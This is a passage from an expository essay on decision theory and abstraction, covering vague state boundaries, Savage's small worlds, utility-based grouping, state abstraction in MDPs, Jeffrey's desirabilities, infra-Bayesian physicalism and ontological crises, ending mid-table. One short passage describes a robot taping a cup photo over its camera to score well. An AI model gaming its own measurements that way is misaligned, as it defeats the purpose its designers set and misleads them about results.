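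David Chapman, a former AI researcher, gives an example in which the boundary of what counts as water changes. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first can't see any and asks where it is. The second answers, "In the cells of the eggplant." The refrigerator's contents are the same for both speakers, but they count as containing water for someone worried about frost damage to vegetables and not for someone who is thirsty. A single φ for "water" would be wrong for one of them.

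In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo uses Chapman's example together with cases of approximation. "There is a grocery store 500 metres from my house" may be roughly true but not exactly true. Ngo proposes that truth comes in degrees. This would handle such claims one at a time, but it causes trouble when people reason from one claim to another. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and "Every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre" is exactly true. Together they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which sounds absurd because the Earth has mountains. Ngo concludes that people should assess whole models instead of separate sentences. Inside the spherical model, the statement about equal distances is true. The model as a whole is close to the truth, and it is excellent for astronomy but useless for deciding where to ski. People also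 have models of how liquids flow that are far richer than anything they can put into sentences, which may be partly why Hayes found liquids so hard.

Ngo admits that nobody knows how to define the degrees of truth in this proposal. In the comments, John Wentworth, a researcher who studies abstraction, argues that they are a step in the wrong direction. The error in "500 metres" is a distance, so it is naturally measured in metres, not degrees of truth. The same reply works for the Earth. Its whole surface, including mountains, lies between 6,350 and 6,390 kilometres from its centre, and that statement is true without qualification. In the eggplant example, a number such as "0.4 true" doesn't explain how people work out which meaning a speaker intends.

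Wentworth's alternative stays within probability theory and relies on latent variables, quantities that an agent infers but never observes directly. These can include what a speaker means by "water" or whether an object is a cup. Ngo objects that there may be nothing to infer. For example, a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have considered whether people uploaded to computers would count as human, so no fact about the friend's brain settles whether they would. Wentworth replies that a latent variable can remain uncertain even after the agent has learned the entire physical state of the world. An agent might model a gas as having a temperature that determines how widely its particles' speeds vary. If she then learned every particle's velocity, she would know the temperature almost exactly, but some uncertainty would remain, just as a long series of throws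 never quite proves that a die is fair. For the air in an empty cup, that uncertainty would be around one part in a hundred billion.

This has a consequence for utility. If S is a latent variable such as "is a cup", and V assigns utilities to its values, an agent can rate a complete physical state x by

U(x) = Σ P(s|x)·V(s)

where the sum runs over the values s of S. Suppose that, knowing every atom of a badly chipped cup, she gives a probability of 0.7 to its being a cup. If a cup is worth 10 to her and a non-cup 0, the object is worth 7. The sharp rule φ has become a soft one, and the formula for expected utility still works.

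But the 0.7 is an odd sort of probability. When a commenter asked what could resolve the remaining uncertainty, Wentworth answered that nothing could. A person who is 70% sure can usually look for more evidence, or bet and wait for the result, but neither is possible here. The number behaves much like Ngo's degree of truth, with the advantage that the rules for combining probabilities are well understood. Wentworth would identify cups as statistical clusters of similar objects, but another commenter doubts that this works on its own. The clusters depend on which features the agent compares, and taking those features from the way people already talk about cups would copy their abstraction without explaining it.

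### Nothing to assign utilities to

The argument against expected utility builds on these cases. The formula sums over states, exactly one of which will occur. States described at the atomic level meet this condition, but no agent can use them. An agent could use coarser states such as "cup intact" and "cup broken", but the border between them is inexact and shifts with the speaker's purpose. If so, the formula has no suitable s, and an agent has nothing to attach a utility to. Ngo takes a slightly weaker position, keeping Bayesian reasoning for cases simple enough that the agent already has all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true.

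How much the missing border matters depends on the decision. Suppose that reaching across the table leaves the cup intact with probability 0.9 and chips it with probability 0.1. An intact cup is worth 10, and reaching around the cup is safe but costs 0.5 in effort, for a total of 9.5. If a chipped cup is worth u, reaching across has an expected utility of

0.9·10 + 0.1·u = 9 + 0.1·u

This is higher than 9.5 whenever u is above 5, so someone who is unsure whether a chipped cup is worth 6 or 9 should reach across in either case. If she is unsure whether it is worth 3 or 9, she can't use the formula to decide until she settles on one.

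A commenter on Ngo's essay says that people don't have to eliminate vagueness, only reduce it until no important decision depends on it. Another replies that asking what somebody meant won't always achieve this, because people also think in vague concepts. Both seem right. Vague borders prevent expected utility from ranking some choices, which is a real limitation, but it can still rank others. The objection is stronger when the agent's model leaves out a distinction altogether. For example, a robot whose model contains only "intact" and "broken" can't assign a separate utility to a chipped object.

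Nicolas Villarreal objects on different grounds, arguing that agents never rank states of the world. Villarreal's model agent has three parts. The first is a function g that turns raw signals X, such as a camera image, into internal variables such as "cup on table". The second is a function f that works out how those variables depend on one another, which gives the agent a world model Ω = f(g(X)). The third ranks possible plans. It receives only the outputs of the other two, which are always slightly out of date because encoding a signal takes time. Villarreal infers that a plan has no fixed place in the ranking, since the same plan might deserve to come first, fourth or tenth depending on what the world turns out to be like.

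The argument is meant to answer a challenge from Yudkowsky, who asked for an example of an agent that has incoherent preferences but avoids dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Villarreal's example is a scientist who searches for alien life. The search could end in an invasion, a peaceful first contact or just a Nobel prize. The scientist ranks these outcomes very differently and has no idea which is likely. She searches anyway, for the thrill of discovery, and loses nothing she cares about by doing so.

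An option that can turn out well or badly can still have a single place in a ranking. If the scientist thought there was a 1% chance of a contact worth 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of an invasion worth −5,000, with every other result worth 0, the search would have an expected utility of 10 − 5 = 5, just above staying at home. Villarreal replies that the scientist has no basis for such probabilities. If so, the scientist may have no settled preference between searching and staying at home, which would violate the completeness axiom. But having no preference is different from having contradictory ones, and the cause is her ignorance of what is out there. A scientist who perceived the world directly, without internal variables, would be just as ignorant of distant planets.

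If she enjoys searching, she gets utility from the search itself and her choice is coherent. Villarreal anticipates this and answers that it depends on how finely one divides her options. But a single choice is always compatible with some coherent set of preferences, so an example of incoherence would need several conflicting choices, such as paying to swap A for B, B for C and C for A.

Villarreal is right that agents work with representations, but it doesn't follow that they rank representations. A price list is ink on paper, but its prices are the prices of cups. The risk is that a representation won't match the object. A robot that ranks plans by its variable "cup on table" might score just as well by taping a photograph of a cup over its camera. It has a reason to do so if its designers made it score plans by what it predicts the camera will show, rather than by what its model predicts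 about the cup.

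## The view that expected utility works over coarse states

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) gave expected utility one of its standard foundations, but insisted that people can apply it only to simplified versions of their problems. His axioms go further than von Neumann and Morgenstern's because they let us derive an agent's probabilities, as well as her utilities, from her preferences. In his framework, the world has a set of states, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. The "world" can be anything the agent is concerned with, such as a single egg.

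Suppose a carton holds a dozen eggs, one of them brown, and each egg is either good or rotten. The carton has 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the brown egg can use a smaller world with two states, "good" and "rotten", each of which covers 2,048 states of the carton. This smaller world still covers every possible state of the carton, but it ignores differences among the other eleven eggs. Similarly, the states "cup intact" and "cup broken" each cover many possible arrangements of atoms.

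### Small worlds and the grand world

An agent who took the proverb "look before you leap" to its limit would make only one decision in her life. She would compare every possible policy for the rest of her life, in full detail and against every possible state of the world, and pick one. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nothing people can do even resembles it. They cannot plan a picnic or play chess that way either. Instead, they consider only a small world with few states and few acts, and compare their options within it. Savage could not state criteria for choosing a small world. He thought the choice might depend on judgment and experience, though he noted that people largely agree about it in practice.

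Savage concludes that an outcome in a small world is really a gamble in the grand world, the full world that the small one simplifies. In one of his examples, Jones chooses among three seemingly certain outcomes: buying a sedan for a thousand dollars, buying a convertible for the same price, or keeping the money. But the value of the convertible depends on whether he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country, and he would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money. "Cup intact" is also a gamble, since an intact cup might last for years or fall off a shelf tomorrow.

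Treating a gamble as an outcome causes errors if its value depends on which small-world state occurs. Suppose Jones can have one of two tickets. One wins the convertible if next summer is sunny and the other if it is wet, and he thinks sun and rain equally likely. The car would be worth 9 to him in a sunny summer and 3 in a wet one, and no car is worth 0. The sunny ticket is therefore worth 0.5·9 = 4.5 and the wet ticket 0.5·3 = 1.5. But if he uses a small world in which "convertible" has a single utility, the average of 6, both tickets seem to be worth 0.5·6 = 3.

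Savage's consistency condition excludes such cases. For any outcomes f and f′ and any event B in the small world that has some chance of occurring, it requires that

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

Learning that B has occurred must not change the expected difference in value between the two outcomes. For Jones, the difference between a convertible and no car is 6 on average but 9 if the summer is sunny, so the condition fails.

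Jones's choices might not reveal the failure. If he correctly prefers the sunny ticket, his preferences can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but they fit a probability of 0.5·9/6 = 0.75 for a sunny summer instead of the 0.5 he believes. Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the axioms, and a microcosm if it also has the right probabilities. Savage thought there was little risk of mistaking one for the other, but he was uneasy that he had no practical test, because checking the condition seems to require the knowledge of the grand world that a small world is meant to make unnecessary. Some cases are clearly safe, such as an ordinary lottery, where the numbers drawn have no bearing on what a car is worth.

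A similar problem could arise with the cup. If a reaching arm would knock it onto a laptop, and a person walking past would knock it onto a bare floor, "broken" is worse after reaching than after walking. The agent can fix this by splitting "broken" into two outcomes, or by giving "broken" a different utility for each act.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017) discuss a closely related condition in *Risk writ large*. Expected utility gives the same answer for coarse outcomes as for fine ones if the utility of each coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the fine outcomes it covers. For example, a gamble with a 1/3 chance each of utilities 0, 1 and 2 has an expected utility of 1. Merging the two worst outcomes gives a 2/3 chance of 0.5 and a 1/3 chance of 2, and the expected utility is still 1.

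Some rival theories lack this property. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the version that Thoma and Weisberg examine, the original gamble is worth 5/9. Merging the two worst outcomes into one, valued at their risk-weighted average of 1/4, lowers this to 4/9, because it changes how the risk is spread. Users of the theory therefore have to describe outcomes in full, which undermines its best-known application. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Expected utility rules out this combination, while Buchak's theory allows it if the million is treated as a sure outcome. However, a life with an extra million dollars can still go well or badly, and when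 Thoma and Weisberg include a modest amount of this uncertainty, the same version of Buchak's theory ranks the gamble above the million. Agents that have to use coarse outcomes therefore have a good reason to prefer expected utility to Buchak's theory.

### The cup decision with numbers

Suppose a person who wants the salt can either reach across a cup or walk round the table. An intact cup is worth 10 to her and a broken one −40. Reaching breaks the cup with probability 0.1. Walking breaks it with probability 0.01 and takes effort that she values at −2.

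EU(reach) = 0.9·10 + 0.1·(−40) = 5

EU(walk) = 0.99·10 + 0.01·(−40) − 2 = 7.5

She should walk. But she may not value all intact cups equally, or all broken ones. An intact cup may have a new scratch, and a broken one may be in two pieces or two hundred. Suppose these hidden details can raise or lower the utility of any outcome by up to 1. Since an expected utility is an average, it can't be off by more than the largest error in the utilities it averages. The expected utility of walking is therefore at least 6.5 and that of reaching is at most 6, so she should walk whatever the details are.

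More generally, if hidden details change each utility by at most δ, the better option stays better as long as its lead is more than 2δ. Walking leads by 2.5 here, so it stays better for any δ below 1.25. This bound is pessimistic because it allows the details to make every outcome worse if she walks and better if she reaches. If an intact cup has the same utility under both acts, and so does a broken one, walking leads by 0.09 times the difference between those two utilities, minus 2. Changing each utility by 1 then reduces the difference from 50 to 48 at worst, which lowers the lead from 2.5 to 2.32.

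Hidden details can matter more through their effect on the probabilities. Suppose the 0.1 chance of breaking the cup by reaching is an average of 0.02 with a tight sleeve and 0.18 with a loose one, with the two sleeves equally likely. With a tight sleeve, reaching is worth 10 − 50·0.02 = 9, more than the 7.5 from walking. If she doesn't know which sleeve she has on, walking is still the right choice. But if she checks first, she can reach when the sleeve is tight and walk when it is loose, for an average of 0.5·9 + 0.5·7.5 = 8.25. Checking is therefore worth up to 0.75. She can use expected utility to decide whether to make a description finer, but only if she has already thought that her sleeve might matter.

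### Grouping states by their utilities

Horvitz and Klein (2013), in *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization*, developed a method for building coarse states from utilities. Let u(A, H) be the utility of doing A when the detailed state is H. For a group C of detailed states, they define the span in utility as

Uspan(A, C) = max u(A, H) − min u(A, H)

where the maximum and minimum are over the states H in C. The span is the most an agent can be wrong about the utility of A if she knows only that the state is somewhere in C. The span of the group as a whole is the largest of these values over all the actions she might take. Their program, TUBA, starts with each detailed state in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. A designer then sets a limit on the span and uses the coarsest groups that stay within it.

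An agent can choose between actions by storing only the highest and lowest utility for each group. If the lowest possible expected utility of one action is at least as high as the highest possible expected utility of every other, she can safely take it. Walking round the table passes this test because its expected utility is at least 6.5, while that of every other action is at most 6. If no action passes, she can split some of the groups and try again.

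Horvitz and Klein illustrate the method with an imaginary robot that collects rubbish in a computer science department. Its engineers rate each action in each type of room for efficiency and for not annoying people. At first they give efficiency a weight of 0.9 and not annoying people a weight of 0.1. Beeping for help then has a utility of 0.76 in an office and 0.80 in a hallway. The utilities of the other actions differ more between rooms, but within the tolerance the engineers have chosen, so they group offices, hallways and classrooms together, and the robot doesn't need sensors to tell them apart. After the robot disrupts several classes and meetings, the engineers swap the weights. Beeping still has a utility of 0.80 in a hallway, but only 0.44 in an office. The engineers now group offices with classrooms and restrooms, and hallways with stairwells.

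So the right groups depend on the agent's utilities even when the building stays the same. This partly answers Chapman's example of water in the eggplant, since each speaker can use a φ for "water" that fits their own utilities.

The coarsest useful grouping is a classical planner's goal, which divides all outcomes into successes and failures. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) shows that maximising the probability of reaching a goal is equivalent to maximising expected utility only if the utility function has just two values. Someone who asks for three library books, but would settle for two if the third is out on loan, needs at least three utility values. Two values are also too few at the table. If the goal is to have the salt and an intact cup, walking succeeds with probability 0.99 and reaching with probability 0.9, so the planner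 would choose walking even if it lowered utility by 20 instead of 2.

### Repeated choices

In a sequence of choices, states in the same group also need to have similar futures. A cup in the middle of the table may have the same value as one near the edge, but a robot about to wipe the table should treat them differently.

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Dearden and Boutilier point out in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning* that most methods for finding the best policy have to list every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of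 variables that describe them.

Two states can be grouped without any loss if they have the same rewards and if each action gives them the same probability of moving into each group. Such a grouping is called a bisimulation, and in 1997 Thomas Dean and Robert Givan named the search for the coarsest one "model minimization". Suppose a cup is blue or red, and is in the middle of the table, near the edge, or broken, which makes six states. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the cup is intact. Wiping the table breaks a cup in the middle with probability 0.01 and a cup near the edge with probability 0.2. The procedure first groups states with equal rewards, which gives "intact" and "broken". It then splits any group whose members have different chances of moving into some group, so "intact" becomes "middle" and "edge". Colour affects neither the rewards nor these chances,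 so the procedure stops at three groups, each containing both blue and red cups.

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged the main kinds of state abstraction in order, from finest to coarsest, by what the states in a group must have in common:

- the rewards and the chances of moving into each group, for every action, as in bisimulation;
- the long-run value of every action, under every policy that treats grouped states alike;
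- the long-run value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, written Q*(s, a) for action a in state s;
- the best action and its long-run value;
- the best action alone.

With any of these abstractions except the last, an agent that solves the coarse problem exactly gets an optimal policy for the detailed problem. The last can fail, for example, when a robot is putting down a cup. Once the cup is down, the best action is to leave it alone, whether it is in the middle of the table or near the edge. An abstraction that preserves only the best action can therefore group these two states together, which leaves the robot no reason to put the cup in the middle.

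Small differences in behaviour can also prevent exact grouping. If red cups were slightly heavier and broke with probability 0.0101 instead of 0.01, the procedure would have to keep colour. At the atomic level hardly any two cups behave exactly alike, so a useful abstraction has to group states that are only similar. Dearden and Boutilier do this by dropping facts that barely affect value, while keeping every fact that influences a relevant one. The time needed to build their abstract problem doesn't grow with the number of states, and they can compute a limit on how much value the agent loses. The agent can also use the coarse policy as a set of default reactions and search in more detail whenever she has time.

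Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, asks three things of an abstraction: it should preserve near-optimal behaviour, an agent should be able to construct it efficiently, and it should make planning or learning faster. A bound that David Abel, Ellis Hershkowitz and Michael Littman published in 2016 concerns the first of these. Suppose that for any two states in the same group, and for every action, the values of Q* differ by at most ε. If the agent solves the coarse problem and follows the resulting policy in the detailed one, then from any starting state

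loss in value ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and it appears twice as a factor in the bound. The coarse problem averages over the members of each group, so the estimated value of an action can be off by ε. Estimates for the next step have the same kind of error, discounted by γ, and so on, for a total of ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate the action she picks by this much and underrate the best action by the same amount, so a single choice can be worse than the best one by 2ε/(1 − γ). She makes such a choice at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

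Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. The last column of the table is for an agent who already knows Q* and, for every member of a group, takes the action that is best for one of them. Her losses don't build up through the estimates, so her bound is only 2ε/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible total reward | Bound on loss when solving the coarse problem | Bound on loss when Q* is known |
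|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 |

With a horizon of ten steps, the bound for the coarse problem guarantees that the agent loses no more than a fifth of the highest possible reward. With a horizon of a hundred steps, it allows a loss of 200, which is more than the highest possible reward of 100, so it guarantees nothing. To limit the loss to 10 at that horizon, ε would have to be 0.0005. Actual losses may be far smaller, because the worst case requires errors that mislead the agent at every step. The bound therefore helps support the use of coarse states for short tasks such as fetching the salt, but defending their use for long tasks requires evidence about how particular abstractions perform.

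### Knowing which details are harmless

A critic can object that all these methods assume the agent already has the information that is hardest to get. TUBA needs the utilities of the detailed outcomes before it can group them. Bisimulation needs the full list of states and transitions, and an agent who knows Q* has already solved the detailed problem. Even the simple calculation for the cup assumed that hidden details change each utility by at most 1. Being able to check that bound atom by atom would make coarse states unnecessary, but without such a check the agent seems to be guessing.

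The philosopher Daniel Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, replies that theories without probabilities have this difficulty too. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, supports the reply with a story by Daniel Dennett about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans, and the bomb explodes while it is proving facts about the wagon's wheels. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant facts, is still listing them when the bomb goes off. None of these robots uses probabilities or utilities. Chess is a similar example, since its rules involve no chance and yet nobody can search the whole game.

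Greco therefore divides decision-making into two stages. The agent first builds a small world and then applies something close to expected utility within it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace expected utility with rules or yes-or-no beliefs, because they would need the first stage too. But it doesn't explain how the first stage works, and Greco says nobody has explained that yet.

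An agent who tried to protect herself by adding a state called "something else happens" would have to give it a utility. Suppose the person at the table assigns a probability of 0.01 to unforeseen events on the walk. If she values them at −300, walking is worth 0.99·7.5 − 3 = 4.425, and she should reach across after all. If she values them at 0, walking is worth 7.425 and she should walk. She has no basis in her small world for choosing either figure. Greco recommends being ready to replace the small world when something unexpected happens, instead of trying to allow for everything in advance.

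*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) makes a similar proposal, in which agents enlarge their small worlds over time. In Savage's ideal picture, spelling out more considerations never changes the choice, because the agent has already taken them into account implicitly. The paper accepts that further thought can change the choice. An agent might then commit herself to one bet when more thought would have led her to a bet on the other side, and the two bets together would lose money for certain. The paper considers this harmless because nobody who remembered making the first bet would make the second.

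Agents can enlarge their small worlds without looking at atoms. A person who has handled hundreds of cups has good evidence that intact cups are worth roughly the same to her, even though she has never listed their particles. If cups near the edge keep falling, she can split the state "on the table" in two, as the bisimulation procedure would, but based on experience instead of a complete model. She can also refine her utilities. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends classic results on the value of information to this case, and finds that pausing to clarify one's values has positive expected utility under quite general conditions. Someone who can't decide whether a chipped cup is worth 3 or 9 to her may therefore benefit from thinking about it before reaching for the cup.

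This is the best reply a defender of coarse states can give. Its success depends partly on whether the physical world allows groupings that stay reliable, and also on whether the agent survives her mistakes. If the agent's small world contains only cups and somebody has just mopped the floor, she will walk round the table and may fall. She can include wet floors in her next decision if she is only bruised, but not if the fall kills her.

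## The view that utility attaches to propositions, with no lowest level

Like Savage, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated outcomes such as "cup intact" as gambles. But his theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), does not require a grand world. An agent assigns a desirability to the proposition "the cup is intact". She can divide that proposition into more specific ones, and divide those again, without ever reaching a complete description of the world.

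### Desirability by averaging

A proposition is anything that can be true or false, and Jeffrey's agent gives each one both a probability and a desirability. Acts are propositions too. "I reach across the cup" differs from "it will rain" only in that the agent can make it true. If a proposition p can come true in several incompatible ways p₁, p₂ and so on, then its desirability is

Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ|p)·Des(pᵢ)

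For two incompatible propositions A and B, it follows that

Des(A or B) = [P(A)·Des(A) + P(B)·Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a cup can survive the evening unmarked, which has probability 0.8 and desirability 10, or chipped, which has probability 0.1 and desirability 1. Then

Des(the cup survives) = (0.8·10 + 0.1·1) / 0.9 = 9

The 10 and the 1 are also averages. The agent might divide "chipped" into a chip on the rim, with probability 0.05 and desirability −2, and a chip on the base, with probability 0.05 and desirability 4. These average to 1, so the desirability of "the cup survives" is still 9. If she has never thought about where a chip might be, she can use the 1.

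Because acts are propositions, "I reach and the cup breaks" can have a lower desirability than "I walk round and the cup breaks". Savage's agent has to build such differences into her outcomes. This causes trouble because his axioms also require her to rank every possible act, including every assignment of outcomes to states. With ten states and four outcomes there are 4¹⁰ acts, more than a million, and many are nonsense. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, and some act must produce that outcome when the weather is cold. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions that she thinks have some chance of being true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a defence of Jeffrey's framework, counts this as an advantage, along with the agent's ability to include propositions about her own choices and beliefs.

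The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that supports the theory. It applies to an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and who never ranks "A or B" above both A and B or below both. She must also meet a more technical condition called impartiality, of which Jeffrey wrote, "The axiom is there because we need it". Some probabilities and desirabilities then represent her preferences.

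The theorem also requires the propositions to be "atomless", which means that every proposition divides into more specific ones. The term is unrelated to physical atoms. Repeated coin tosses are enough to meet this requirement. "The cup survives" divides into "the cup survives and the coin lands heads" and "the cup survives and the coin lands tails", a second toss divides each of those, and so on. But most of these finer propositions make no difference to what anyone wants.

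One weakness of Bolker's theorem, which Savage's lacks, is that an agent's preferences may not determine her beliefs. Suppose she gives the cup a 0.55 chance of breaking, and that breaking has a desirability of −9 and surviving 11, so her prospects as a whole are worth 0. Now multiply the probability of every proposition X by 1 + Des(X)/50, and divide its desirability by the same factor. Breaking now has a probability of 0.451 and surviving 0.549. The new numbers still obey the averaging rule, and if nothing is as bad as −50 for her, they rank every proposition in the same order as before. The same preferences therefore fit a person who expects the cup to break and a person who expects it to survive. According to the encyclopedia, this may be one of the main reasons why economists, who prefer to infer beliefs from choices, have largely ignored the theory. Philosophers who accept beliefs as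 facts about the agent in their own right can restore a unique answer by adding conditions on those beliefs.

### Tables and quarks on an equal footing

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes replacing reductive utility with Jeffrey's framework. An agent infers both tables and quarks from her experience, so neither is the more basic object of her preferences. She can value an intact cup directly, without a cup-detector. If she later learns about quarks, she can add propositions about them to the ones she already has. Demski doubts that people have utility functions, even approximately, but finds it much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

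This view is compatible with the idea that two physically identical worlds must contain the same cups. A complete description of the world may exist, and the agent may believe that it does, even if she can't state it and has no preference about it.

For a decision with a few well-chosen coarse states, Jeffrey's formula and Savage's give the same answer, but Jeffrey's averaging rule also gives the agent a check on her coarse values that she can carry out. She compares "chipped" with more specific propositions that she can think about, such as "chipped on the rim". To apply Savage's consistency condition, she would have to compare the small world with a grand world that she has no way to survey. Even with the averaging rule, she will miss an error that depends on a distinction she has never considered.

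Demski also applies the framework to the button, which is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 otherwise. This utility is uncomputable, but an agent can easily track its expected value. Suppose she assigns probability 1/4 to never pressing the button, 3/8 to pressing it on the first day, 3/16 to the second, and so on, halving each day. After n days without a press, the probability that she ever presses it is 3/(3 + 2ⁿ). The expected value is 5 at the start, 2 after one day, and about −9.9 after ten. She never has to search an endless future, and she can see that pressing the button now is worth 10.

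Kosoy's review of the essay describes a case in which this doesn't work. Somebody picks a computer program by flipping coins, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. Anyone can find out whether the button goes down on day n by running the program for n steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program stops, and no algorithm can compute that number. Demski's method therefore works for only some beliefs about the future, and Kosoy doubts that such beliefs are common.

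Demski admits that the framework doesn't make the calculations tractable either, since expectations can be extremely hard to compute when an agent's beliefs are complicated. Removing the lowest level doesn't reduce the number of propositions the agent must be consistent about. Using "and", "or" and "not", an agent can combine five independent yes-or-no sentences into 2³² propositions with different meanings, about 4.3 billion. The agent doesn't have to store a number for each one, but the numbers it does use must be consistent with one another.

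Demski prefers a version that relaxes this demand. It relies on logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, before anyone has worked out whether they are true. The probabilities act as prices in a market. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the cup survives and costs 0.7, and another pays 1 if the cup breaks and costs 0.5. A trader can sell one of each for 1.2 and pay out only 1, so the buyer is certain to lose 0.2. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a Dutch book. A logical inductor keeps adjusting its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Its prices can be inconsistent for a while, as long as the inconsistencies are too hard to exploit.

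In this version the agent has no utility function. She treats utility as one more uncertain quantity, and may revise her estimate of it in any way that is not too easy to exploit. This is closer to how a limited agent could behave, but Demski grants that if delay has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button for ever while always believing that she would eventually press it. The known algorithm for logical induction is also far too slow for practical use, so it too is an ideal for real agents to approximate.

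Kosoy agrees with Demski that preferences should not depend on the current state of physics, but considers the propositional answer only a hint of a solution. A complete theory would specify the language in which an agent forms her propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and it would include useful proven results about such agents. Demski seems to expect logical induction to provide all this, but the essay doesn't show that it can. This gap is serious because Jeffrey's theory takes the meaning of "the cup survives" for granted, so it doesn't explain how an agent picks out cups.

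### A utility function over computations

Kosoy also argues that the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes changing what the utility function applies to.

An infra-Bayesian agent handles uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and she judges each action by its worst expected utility over the set. If an intact cup is worth 10 and a broken one −40, and she knows only that reaching breaks the cup with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, then she values reaching at 0.8·10 + 0.2·(−40) = 0.

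Each of her hypotheses has its own vocabulary for the physical world, which may consist of tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. She also has beliefs about what various computer programs would output. The bridge transform, a mathematical procedure, combines the two to determine which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. For example, if somebody works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, the display depends on the answer, so the universe has run that computation. Utility depends only on which programs run and what they output, so the agent can switch from a theory of atoms to one of quantum fields without redefining what she wants.

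Someone who wants cups has to express this as a wish about computations. Kosoy discusses a similar agent that wants paperclips in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan. The agent would need a model of physics in which it can define a paperclip, and would then want the universe to run simulations of that physics with many paperclips in them. A world made of real paperclips counts as one way of running the computation. This approach still needs a cup-detector, because somebody has to define a cup within the chosen physics. It also makes a simulated cup as valuable as a china one, which would not satisfy the woman who wants her grandmother's cup to be in its cupboard.

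The original version has a stranger consequence, the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a program not run. Suppose she cares only about the experiences of seeing a red room and seeing a green room. She must rate a universe with both experiences at least as highly as one with only one of them, and a universe with neither must be the worst. In general, she cannot rate any outcome below the destruction of everything, and she cannot want to reduce suffering by having fewer computations of people who suffer.

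Kosoy traces the principle to the fact that a description of the world can always be refined. Something smaller may lie beneath the quantum fields and run further programs, so the agent can never be certain that a program is not running. The agent judges actions by the worst case, and if it wanted a program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program was running. Bolker's propositions can also be refined without end, but this is harmless because the desirabilities of the more specific propositions must average out to that of the original.

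Ogren's (2025) sequel, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, removes the restriction with a new "conservative" bridge transform, which allows an agent to conclude that certain programs are not running. The new transform also has a drawback. An agent that starts with no idea how computations and physics are connected becomes confident that they are not connected at all. Ogren says the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of how such agents learn. Kosoy told Filan that the amount of computation depends on the range of hypotheses the agent considers. The computation is impossible with all computable hypotheses, as it is for AIXI, and it remains an open question which smaller ranges would make it efficient.

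### Carrying a utility function into a new model

An agent whose utility function is defined over propositions can also face an ontological crisis, in which it adopts a better model of the world that lacks the things its utility function refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a method for translating the utility function from the old model to the new one.

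Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. Both models have the same possible actions and observations, so the models can be compared.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. It can translate its utility function as follows:

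1. It sets up a map φ that gives, for each new position, a probability for each old position. It also sets up a map ψ in the other direction.
2. It tests the maps by making predictions in a roundabout way. It translates a new position into the old model using φ, works out what a move would do there, translates the result back using ψ, and compares this with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and compares the observations that the models predict.
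3. It scores each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the correct result is certain and the roundabout prediction gives it probability q, the score is −ln q, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.
4. It adjusts φ and ψ to make the total score as low as it can. The utility of each new position is then the average utility of the old positions that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

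De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points. The table shows the best φ it found, with utilities for the original goal and for a different goal, which is to stand one step from the right end of the old corridor.

| New position | Old position according to φ | Utility if the goal was old position 4 | Utility if the goal was old position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
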